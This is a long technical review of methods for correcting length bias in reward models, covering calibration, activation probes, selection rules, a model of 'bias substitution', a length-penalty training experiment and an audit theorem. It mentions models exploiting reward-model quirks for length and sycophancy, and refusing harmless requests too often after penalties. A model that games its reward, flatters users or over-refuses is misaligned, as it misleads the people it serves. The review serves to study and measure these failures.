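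Post-hoc calibration reversed FsfairX's bias. Before calibration, the model was 39 points more accurate when the correct answer was the elaborate one than when it wasn't. Afterward, it was 20 points less accurate in that case. When choosing among five answers, it went from preferring long ones to preferring short ones. Calibration caused the same kind of reversal in the test of five reward models, but this result comes from a different research group and a reward model that started with a strong length bias. Calibration worked much better for GRM, almost closing the gap between easy and hard pairs and leaving only a slight preference for long answers.

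Shinoda and colleagues say the older corrections trade accuracy on one subset for accuracy on the other. For FsfairX, average accuracy on RM-Bench was 71.3% both before and after calibration. However, some loss on the easy pairs can be appropriate. A biased reward model gets many of them right only because the correct answer happens to be the elaborate one, and removing the bias should remove that advantage. Zhao and colleagues make this point about FiMi-RM, which also lost accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and gained it on the others. The remaining gap between the subsets is a better sign of bias than a loss on either one.

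By that standard, CIRM hardly debiased FsfairX. It avoided the trade-off because it left the model's choices almost unchanged. The authors suggest that the edit changed too few neurons. CIRM had more effect on GRM's choices among five answers, but a 39-point gap remained on RM-Bench.

Training on CIRM's choices still improved the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of reward model and language model, by between 0.4 and 4.4 points. Post-hoc calibration did better than CIRM on this measure in three of the four, but CIRM did better in all four on the ordinary win rate, which isn't adjusted for length. With FsfairX, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points for both language models, less than the 9.6 and 6.7 points Huang and colleagues found with the same reward model. It also lowered the ordinary win rate by 2.7 and 7.2 points.

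### Changing the selection rule

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change how selection uses its scores. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, study rules that add a second term to the score before choosing the best answer. They show that choosing the answer with the highest total can correspond to choosing the one that does best in the worst case, if the reward model's scores could be wrong within certain limits. The formal guarantee covers a randomised version of the rule and does not directly apply to the simpler version.

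One of the rules from Ichihara and colleagues, length-regularised best-of-N, uses the answer's length as the second term, weighted by a constant β. They designed it to offset their language model's tendency to write short answers, and it moved selection further away from short answers than ordinary best-of-N did. Despite its name, it does not correct a reward model's preference for long answers. In experiments on two preference datasets, it outperformed the earlier rules of this kind.

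Adding a length term to the selection rule selects the same answers as adding it to the reward score. With the opposite sign, the term would be equivalent to a length penalty on the reward. The practical advantage is that a developer can choose β by looking at the selected answers, whereas post-hoc calibration sets its correction from a pooled trend. But this rule provides no evidence about whether a length bias returns, because it had no such bias to remove.

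### Whether fitting within prompts explains the better results

The table summarises the methods, with post-hoc calibration for comparison.

| Method | What it changes | Fitting data | Selection test | Effect on length | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc calibration | Scores | Scores and lengths, pooled over prompts | Best of 64, five reward models | Stronger within-prompt correlation in 7 of 10 cases | Length and other traits of selected answers |
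| Probe removal | Activations | Long and short answers to the same prompts | Best of 64, five reward models | Average correlation 0.10 → 0.04 and 0.076 → 0.007 | Length and other traits of selected answers |
| BiasReducer | Reward head | Preference pairs, with directions from pooled answers | Best of 16, 64 and 256, one reward model | 20 to 45 fewer words | Within-prompt correlation, average candidate length |
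| FiMi-RM | The whole reward model | Preference pairs, in batches that mix prompts | Best of 8, two reward models | 15% and 29% fewer characters | Within-prompt correlation, larger N |
| CIRM | Selected neurons | 500 benchmark examples | Best and worst of 5 as training data, two reward models | Small for GRM, none for FsfairX | Quality of the selected answers |
| Length-regularised best-of-N | Selection rule | None for the reward model | Best-of-N on two datasets | Moves away from short answers | Effect on a reward model's length bias |

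Only probe removal and post-hoc calibration have been tested in the same way. Probe removal compares answers to the same prompt, and the algebra of pooling gives good reason to expect this to help. But the methods also differ in other ways. Probe removal edits activations, so its deduction can depend on an answer's content, while calibration's deduction depends only on length. Probe removal also made a weaker correction for the Skywork models on AlpacaEval, where it removed only part of the within-prompt dependence on length. A weaker version of post-hoc calibration might also have avoided some of the reversals.

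An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that comparing answers within prompts may not be what matters. They estimated BiasReducer's edits from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt instead of from individual answers. This cancels whatever the two answers share because of the prompt, but the average gain of BiasReducer-M fell by 2.6, 14.5 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks. The evidence is indirect because the pairs contrast good answers with bad ones, not long answers with short ones. The largest fall was also on Arena-StyleConflict, where a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so overcorrecting for length would not lower the score.

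BiasReducer and FiMi-RM both use statistics pooled across prompts, and both shortened the selected answers without an evident loss of quality. A correction can therefore work under best-of-N selection without being fitted within each prompt, at least for reward models that strongly favour long answers. Both methods were tested on such models, which a pooled correction is most likely to help, and both check the correction against recorded preferences.

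Probe removal may therefore have done better because the probe was fitted within prompts, but the experiments do not establish this. Two further runs on the same 64 answers per prompt would test whether the gain came from within-prompt fitting or from editing activations. One would fit a length curve within prompts and subtract it from the scores. The other would build a probe from long and short answers to different prompts. If the curve did as well as the original probe and the new probe did worse, within-prompt fitting would explain the gain. The opposite result would point to editing activations.

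## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Tests of length corrections usually measure length and overall quality, but a correction can also change other traits that tend to occur with length. Suppose a language model's longer answers are often longer because they contain caveats. A reward model that rewards length then indirectly rewards caveats. If a developer removes the reward for length, selection or training will favour answers that sound more certain, even though nobody changed how the reward model scores certainty.

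Lamparth and colleagues call this shift to another trait "bias substitution" when it doesn't improve true quality. They derive it in a simple mathematical model and report a training experiment in which it seems to have occurred. There is much less evidence that it occurs under best-of-N selection.

### A model with three traits

In the mathematical model, each answer to a prompt has three traits, y₁, y₂ and y₃, which we can think of as length, expressed confidence and accuracy. The true reward depends only on accuracy, but the reward model also gives credit for the other two:

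true reward = w·y₃

reward model's score = a·y₁ + b·y₂ + w·y₃

The weights a, b and w are the points added per unit of each trait. Among the reference policy's answers, each trait is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ₁₃ with accuracy, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

Training with a divergence penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales. Let c = (a, b, w), and let Σ be the matrix of correlations between the traits. The exponent of the new distribution is then

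−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + cᵀy/β = −½ (y − Σc/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − Σc/β) + constant

This is again a normal distribution with the same correlations, but its average has moved from 0 to Σc/β. Each trait moves by its covariance with the score, divided by β:

average length = (a + ρb + σ₁₃w) / β

average confidence = (ρa + b) / β

average accuracy = (σ₁₃a + w) / β

A correction that removes the length term changes its coefficient from a to 0. This changes average confidence by −ρa/β and average accuracy by −σ₁₃a/β, so the true reward changes by −σ₁₃aw/β.

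For example, let a = 1, b = 0.5, w = 1 and β = 2. Let ρ = −0.4, so longer answers tend to sound less confident, and let σ₁₃ = 0.3, so longer answers tend to be more accurate.

| Trait | Average with the length term | Average without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Confidence | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

The correction removes nearly all the growth in length, but confidence rises and accuracy falls. Confidence rises even though the reward model's weight on it stays at 0.5. Before the correction, the credit for length lowered average confidence by 0.20, which offset most of the 0.25 increase from the reward model's preference for confidence.

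The change in confidence doesn't depend on b. If confidence had no effect on the reward (b = 0), the correction would still raise average confidence by 0.20, from −0.20 back to the reference policy's average of 0. A rise in confidence after a length correction therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model rewards confidence. With a positive ρ, the correction would lower confidence instead.

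The relevant correlations are those between traits in the reference policy's own answers. Because the score is an exact weighted sum of the traits, a regression recovers the same a from any sufficiently varied audit distribution. Two developers with different reference policies could therefore apply the same correction and see the same audit results, but one could end up with a more confident language model and the other with a less confident one.

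Lamparth and colleagues also simulated a version in which the score contains a squared length term. They fitted reward models to 100,000 simulated comparisons, 50 times for each setting. The measured shifts in the second trait and the true reward matched the formulas to within 0.001. This confirms the algebra, but real answers may not follow normal distributions.

Part of the lost accuracy in the example comes from weaker optimization. Removing the length term reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.57 to 1.12, and with β fixed, the divergence from the reference policy falls from 0.31 to 0.16 nats. Lowering β to about 1.43 would restore the original divergence and bring average accuracy to 0.70, higher than before the correction. Average confidence would rise further, to 0.35. The correction can therefore lower or raise true quality, depending on whether the developer holds β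 or the divergence fixed.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

There is reason to expect length and confidence to be negatively correlated in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge and elaborate. Reward models also tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and found that all five of their reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

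Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of a length penalty with reinforcement learning rather than best-of-N selection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback and used Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the same five reward models, to score its answers. They lowered each score by λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained the model four times at each setting, with different random seeds.

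The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the language model samples a group of answers, here four. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty limits divergence from the original model. As *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes, this normalisation makes training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

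The larger penalty, λ = 8, was severe. An answer gains 2.7 points by being 34 tokens shorter, and in the Bradley-Terry formula a 2.7-point lead corresponds to a 94% chance of being preferred.

After 600 training steps, Lamparth and colleagues measured length on other UltraFeedback prompts. They tested knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was correct. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the stated probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

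The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
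| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, the model wrote shorter answers, was wrong more often on TriviaQA and stated slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. MMLU accuracy did not change. Sycophancy, measured in the last row as the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the user pushed back, showed no consistent trend.

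The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the wider gap as optimization moving from length to confidence, but the rise in confidence accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.19 increase.

The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would give a single run a margin of only about ±0.03, so the wide interval at λ = 8 means the four runs differed considerably.

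The weaker penalty (λ = 4) brought the average length to 188 tokens, close to the 192 before training, without a clear change in the other measures. Clear harm appeared only at λ = 8, when answers had become shorter than the original model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a penalty that shortens answers below their original length than about one that only cancels the length added by training. Lamparth and colleagues regard λ = 4 as an intermediate case that four seeds were too few to resolve.

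### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Reinforcement learning can make a language model overconfident without any length penalty. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events and found that GRPO made them overconfident. They traced this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. However, the runs at λ = 0 also used GRPO, and their confidence and accuracy did not change, so GRPO alone does not explain the result.

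A large length penalty increases the spread of scores within a group, so dividing by that spread shrinks the part of each score that reflects quality. A weaker quality signal should leave accuracy near its original 0.56, so this effect probably doesn't explain the drop to 0.41.

More seriously, the penalty may have left the model less room to reason. A model trained to be brief may skip the recall or checking that would have led it to the right answer, and may not become less confident as a result. The MMLU results do little to rule this out, because Lamparth and colleagues scored only a single answer letter on that test. They did not report how long the TriviaQA replies were. Comparing replies of equal length from the penalised and unpenalised models would help separate the effect of brevity from a change in what the model says.

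Some of the extra errors could also be refusals or incomplete answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because they graded replies against known answers. That grading doesn't rule refusals out, since a refusal would also count as wrong. The high stated confidence is better evidence against refusals, because a model that declines to answer is unlikely to state an 84% chance of being right.

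The link from the reward model to stated confidence is also indirect. GRPO learns only from answers the model writes during training, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about stated confidence. UltraFeedback prompts seldom ask for a probability, so the higher stated confidence on TriviaQA probably carried over from some other change, such as less hedging in ordinary answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure hedging or test whether the reward model had come to rely more on confidence. They suggest regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence within prompts, holding length fixed.

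Reward models may also differ in how they score confident answers. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model penalised them and another, ArmoRM, rewarded them. That comparison used only two pairs of answers, so the results from Fein and colleagues deserve much more weight.

Other training experiments suggest that after one trait is corrected, optimization can favour an untreated one, though which one varies. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Miao and colleagues (2025), who used a similar length penalty with three other language models. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the models became overly cautious, refusing too often. But Miao and colleagues only gave examples of the refusals and did not measure them against an unpenalised model. In image classification, Li and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a classifier's reliance on one misleading cue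 increased its reliance on another.

The safest conclusion is that the strong length penalty caused the loss of accuracy and calibration in this setup. It has not been shown that this happened because the reward model gives confident answers higher scores.

### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined data that Cheng and colleagues (2026) had collected from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the posts they used, other users had judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer that endorses the poster's behaviour is probably sycophantic. A language model judge labelled 38.7% of the 14,375 open-ended answers, which came from eight language models, as endorsing the poster's behaviour.

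After adjustment for the model and the post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A likely reason is that disagreement takes more explaining. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers less often mentioned the other person's point of view.

In a separate query, the language models had also judged whether the author was at fault. Answers from models that cleared the author were 15.0 characters shorter, but the interval ran from 30.3 characters shorter to 0.3 longer, so there was no reliable link between verdict and length. The verdict agreed with the endorsement label for only 72.1% of the answers. The endorsement label is more relevant because it describes the answer whose length was measured.

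If shorter answers are also more likely to be endorsing among one model's answers to the same prompt, a length penalty would favour endorsing answers. This cannot be tested with the data, because each model wrote only one answer per post. The association also differs between settings. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a language model to exploit either length or sycophancy increased both. In that setting, a length penalty might reduce sycophancy.

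Developers can try to avoid substitution between known traits by correcting them together. In the three-trait example, also removing the confidence term would bring average confidence back to 0, though average accuracy would stay at 0.50. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested a joint correction by training reward models on extra examples aimed at length, jargon and vagueness. The share of comparisons in which the models scored the longer answer higher fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. The share fell from 47.5% to about 23% for answers with more jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vaguer answers. However, these results come from fixed pairs of answers, not from the answers that selection or training would produce.

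### Substitution under best-of-N selection

The three-trait model also applies to best-of-N selection. As with length earlier, the expected shift in each trait is its within-prompt correlation with the score, times its standard deviation, times m(N). The table uses N = 64 and the same weights and correlations as the training example.

| Trait | Correlation with score, before | Correlation with score, after | Shift before | Shift after |
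|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.70 | 0.09 | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| Confidence | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.94 | 2.09 |

Best-of-N selection raises confidence, as training does, but it also raises accuracy. It depends only on the order of the scores, so removing the length term does not weaken the optimization, whereas it does in training with a fixed β. This case is not bias substitution, because accuracy improves. But selected answers are now about one standard deviation more confident than average, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that change.

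Best-of-N and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so a correction that changes the answers' relative scores can affect other traits under either method. But GRPO changes the model's weights and can carry a habit over to other tasks, which is how training on UltraFeedback prompts could lower accuracy on TriviaQA. Best-of-N only chooses among answers the reference policy has already written, so using it on UltraFeedback prompts cannot change the model's answers to trivia questions. The 15-point loss is therefore not an estimate of the effect of best-of-N selection.

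The test of five reward models and Liu and colleagues' selection test have no published results for confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so they cannot show whether substitution occurred. According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey of 30 debiasing papers, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tracked sycophancy among up to 32 candidates after penalising it in the reward. They did not measure answer quality or other traits.

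Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the closest direct measurement in the survey. They retrained a reward model on altered answers to reduce its reliance on misleading traits in general. At every N tested, best-of-N selection with the retrained model produced refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the original. The increase is small and has no reported margin of error. Results on the main tasks also improved, so even if the increase is real, it would be an unwanted side effect of a useful correction, not bias substitution.

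## What evidence shows that a debiasing method works

A correction can improve answers while also shifting a trait it did not target, as may have happened with refusals in Srivastava and colleagues' retrained reward model. Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify corrections by asking whether true reward rose and whether an off-target trait moved. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed audit distribution is enough to answer these questions in general. They also surveyed 30 debiasing papers and found none with enough evidence to answer both. However, the proof shows only that hidden failures are possible, not that they are common. Fixed benchmarks do predict the results of best-of-N selection fairly well when reward models differ widely in quality.

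### The possible outcomes

Both questions compare the answers that selection or training produces with the original scores to those it produces with the corrected scores.

| True reward | No off-target trait moved | An off-target trait moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

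Suppose a debiasing method targets a reward model's preference for long answers. The method succeeds if accuracy rises and the answers stay as confident and as flattering as before. If accuracy rises but the answers also become more confident, the result is a contaminated success, which is easy to mistake for a clean one because the overall result improved. If removing the credit for length lowers quality without changing any other unwanted trait, the method has overcorrected.

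The table does not include the targeted trait, so a correction can count as a success even if selection still favours long answers. A correction that only makes answers 50 words shorter counts as having no effect, unless brevity is part of the true reward. The table classifies corrections by whether they helped, so showing that the length bias is gone requires separate evidence.

The outcome also depends on the audit answers used to fit the correction. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, fitting the same kind of correction on audit answers that were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success. With the same reward model and reference policy, the change in true reward went from −0.10 to +0.14.

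### Why audit data cannot identify the outcome

The impossibility theorem concerns training with a divergence penalty. It states that there are four reference policies for which all the audit data are identical, yet the same correction leads to a different outcome with each: success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. The audit data include the traits of every answer, its original and corrected scores, and even its true reward, which no real benchmark has.

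The proof uses the model with three traits from the discussion of bias substitution, with every weight set to 1:

true reward = accuracy

original score = length + confidence + accuracy

corrected score = confidence + accuracy

Among the audit answers, length, confidence and accuracy are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The four reference policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence (ρ) and with accuracy (σ₁₃) in the answers they write. The audit data doesn't include those answers, so any benchmark calculated from it gives the same result for all four policies.

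The table gives the average confidence and true reward after training with β = 1. For the third row, the proof allows any σ₁₃ between 0 and 0.5, and the table uses 0.25.

| ρ | σ₁₃ | Confidence, original → corrected | True reward, original → corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.50 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 | Contaminated success |
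| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.50 → 1.00 | 1.25 → 1.00 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.50 → 1.00 | Overcorrection |

In the top row, the policy's longer answers tend to be less accurate, so removing the credit for length raises accuracy. In the bottom row, longer answers tend to be more accurate, so removing that credit lowers accuracy.

With the corrected scores, average confidence and average true reward are 1.00 in every row. The rows differ only in what the original scores would have produced, so measuring the corrected model's output is not enough either. Showing that the method works also requires a comparison with a run that used the original scores.

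Confidence falls in the row labelled harmful substitution. This fits the formal definition, which counts movement in either direction, but most people would expect optimization moving onto another trait to mean that the trait increases. The theorem does not depend on the direction of the change. If ρ were −0.5 in the second and third rows, confidence would rise from 0.50 to 1.00 and every outcome would keep its label.

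The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, accuracy adjusted for style, the correlation between score and true reward, and any combination of these. Adding more traits or prompts to a benchmark does not help if its answers are fixed. Lamparth and colleagues place RewardBench, RM-Bench and the main accuracy score of RewardBench 2 in this class. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena are outside it because they evaluate answers that the language model writes, but neither reports changes in off-target traits.

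The proof requires the audit answers to come from a source other than the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote them, a developer who knows β can weight each answer by exp(score/β), rescale the weights within each prompt, and estimate what training would produce with either set of scores. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but note that the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers the reference policy rarely writes. Best-of-N selection is simpler to test, because if the audit set has 64 answers to each prompt from the reference policy, a developer can run the selection on them directly.

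This exception applies to the best-of-64 test of post-hoc calibration on AlpacaEval, where the audit answers were also the candidates, so the theorem does not explain why the pooled correlation did not show the length dependence there. The theorem describes a different risk, that of checking a correction on a benchmark of other models' answers and then using it with one's own model.

### Measurements that can identify the outcome

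Lamparth and colleagues also prove that two kinds of measurement are sufficient to classify a correction: the average true reward and the average of every misleading off-target trait, each taken under both the policy trained with the original scores and the one trained with the corrected scores. This follows from the definitions of the outcomes, which refer only to these averages. The same measurements can therefore classify a subtraction from the scores, an edit to the activations or a change to the training data.

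The result covers only the traits someone measures. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution among those three but would not notice a rise in invented quotations. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) of Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in Lamparth and colleagues' own training experiment. The audit tested 17 attributes by rewriting answers without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 attributes that a language model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy trained on these scores would not necessarily learn such habits, but the audit suggests which other traits to measure.

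Averages can also hide changes. If a correction makes answers more confident on half the prompts and less confident on the other half, the average confidence may not change.

It is also hard to decide when a trait has stayed the same, since measured changes are rarely exactly zero. By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it is within the margin of error. For off-target traits, this favours small studies, because a test on 50 prompts has such a wide margin that even a large rise in a trait such as confidence could count as no change. A safer rule is to decide in advance how large a change would matter, and to accept that a trait has stayed the same only if the whole confidence interval is below that size.

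Testing more traits makes false alarms more likely. If three independent traits have not changed and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Lamparth and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because they consider a missed substitution worse.

### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published papers on removing biases from reward models or from preference training, and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that its debiasing method worked.

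| Evidence in the paper or in a later retest | Papers |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose in optimized answers, but without the necessary off-target measurements | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true reward in optimized answers | 13 |
| Total | 30 |

No paper in the survey measured confidence in the answers that selection or training produced. This is a serious gap for length corrections because they may discourage hedging.

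The survey does not show that the methods fail. Lamparth and colleagues argue that even harmful substitution remains possible in the 12 papers that reported a gain. But by their definition, a real gain in true reward rules it out, so their argument holds only if the reported gains do not reflect true quality, for example because the judge has the same bias as the reward model. If the gains are real, we still don't know whether the success in these papers was clean or contaminated.

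One unfavourable setting was enough to put a paper in the top row, so the count of five papers there is not a failure rate either. Two of the five, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, are there because of the best-of-64 retest, even though Fein and colleagues' method mostly did well in it.

The standard is also new and demanding. The best-of-64 test by Lamparth and colleagues would not meet it, because it used a single reference policy and did not measure off-target traits. The survey is good evidence that papers claim more than they have measured, but it cannot show how often the corrections do harm.

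### How well fixed benchmarks predict results

Some evidence suggests that real reference policies differ in how traits correlate. The theorem would matter little if they didn't. In the forum data on sycophancy, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the poster's behaviour were shorter on average than other answers for six of the eight language models, but not for the other two. These are averages over many posts, so the correlations among answers to one prompt could be more alike across models.

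A more direct approach is to check whether benchmark scores predict results in use. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among sampled answers to several standard tests, then compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. Across reward models, average benchmark score and average best-of-N result had a correlation of 0.87. The benchmark's factuality questions were the best predictor, and its maths questions predicted maths and coding results particularly well. Correlations were lower for a test of following precise instructions and a test of factual questions about lesser-known subjects.

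*RM-Bench* (2024) similarly reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger improvements from best-of-N selection on code and maths, though the test used only one language model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the results of optimizing against it. They used a synthetic setting in which one reward model stands in for the truth, so the loss of true reward can be calculated exactly. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of error in the preference labels and used each for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the final result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, or 0.67 for reinforcement learning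 with a moderate divergence penalty. Including more answers per prompt in the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

Benchmarks appear less reliable for comparing the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among top models. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024) that compared four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst policy, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The experiment is weak evidence because each policy came from a single training run and the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points.

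These results are compatible. When a comparison includes both poor and excellent reward models, the large differences in quality produce a high correlation. Among models of similar quality, the differences are small enough that other influences can outweigh them.

A debiasing method usually makes a small change to one reward model, so high correlations between benchmark scores and results across models don't help much in judging it. A correlation of 0.87 leaves about half the standard deviation of the results unexplained (√(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49). If results varied between reward models with a standard deviation of 5 points, predictions from the benchmark would typically be off by about 2.5 points. In the best-of-64 test, post-hoc calibration changed maths accuracy by less than that for most reward models. A benchmark score can also stay the same when bias changes a lot. In the test by Shinoda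 and colleagues, calibration reversed FsfairX's length preference but left its average accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged.

The choice of language model matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning uses the reward model only to score answers to the training prompts from the policy being trained. Accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if its prompts or answers are very different from these. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this happened in the *RewardBench 2* experiments, where reward models with high scores sometimes gave poor training results when they came from a different base model than the policy.

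A benchmark is a reasonable way to reject poor reward models before use, but a rise of 2 or 3 points after a length correction is much weaker evidence that the correction worked, especially if the benchmark favours short answers, as RewardBench does.

### A test under best-of-N selection

The procedure below combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with checks that earlier experiments lacked. It tests a length correction, but the same steps would work for other traits.

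1. Fix the candidate pools. Have the reference policy write, for example, 256 answers to each of 2,000 prompts that played no part in fitting the correction. Score every answer with both the original and the corrected reward model. Any difference in the selected answers then comes from the correction and not from a new sample.
2. Select at several values of N, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256. The effect of any remaining length dependence should grow with N.
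3. Repeat the test with a second reference policy from a different developer or base model, and report the two results separately. The impossibility theorem shows why a single policy is not enough.
4. Calculate the correlation between score and length within each prompt, before and after the correction. Report the average for each kind of prompt as well as the overall average, because opposite preferences can cancel.
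5. Compare the length of the selected answer with the average length in its pool. Comparing it only with the answer that the original scores selected would show that the correction shortened the answers, but not whether it went too far.
6. Measure confidence and sycophancy in the selected answers, and add any other trait that the reward model is known to favour. Decide beforehand how large a change would matter.
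7. Measure quality independently of the reward model. Questions with known answers are best. For open-ended prompts, use human raters or a judge that does not follow the same criteria as the reward model, since such a judge would tend to approve its mistakes.
8. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling prompts. Draw 2,000 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each, and recalculate every change. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual answers would make the intervals too narrow, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another.
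9. Vary the strength of the correction from zero to full strength. As noted earlier, this helps to show whether a loss at full strength comes from removing too much or from removing something useful. Choose the strength on one half of the prompts and test it on the other, since the best of several strengths will look better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.

When answers can be checked, step 5 also gives a better target for length than zero difference from the pool average. If someone could recognise correct answers perfectly and chose among them at random, their selections would on average be as long as the correct answers. So if correct answers are 10 words longer than the pool average, an unbiased selection should be about 10 words longer too.

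One pool is enough for every value of N. Put the M answers to a prompt in order of score, from lowest to highest. The answer in position k is then the winner of a random set of N with probability

C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts the sets in which the other N − 1 members all come from the k − 1 answers with lower scores. For M = 4 and N = 2, the four probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging length with these weights uses the whole pool, so the result is less noisy than selecting once from a single random set.

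The number of prompts limits how small a change the test can detect. If the correction changes whether the selected answer is right on 20% of prompts, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.2/500), or 2.0 percentage points, with 500 prompts and 1.0 point with 2,000. At best, a test with 500 prompts can reliably detect a change of 4 points, and most of the changes in published tests are smaller than that.

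The cost is manageable because only the selected answers need an expensive judgement. If two policies each generate 256 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, they produce about a million candidates in total. Selecting with four values of N and two sets of scores leaves at most 32,000 answers to judge.

### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer tests a length correction in this way with two language models, A and B, on 2,000 questions with known answers. On a fixed benchmark, the correction cut the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.35 to 0.01 and raised ranking accuracy by 2 points. The developer decided beforehand that a change of less than 4 points in an off-target trait would not matter.

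| Measure | Model A, original | Model A, corrected | Model B, original | Model B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | +0.30 | +0.04 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Selected length minus pool average, N = 4 (words) | +31 | +4 | +21 | −12 |
| Selected length minus pool average, N = 64 (words) | +70 | +9 | +47 | −28 |
| Correct answers, N = 4 (%) | 60.1 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
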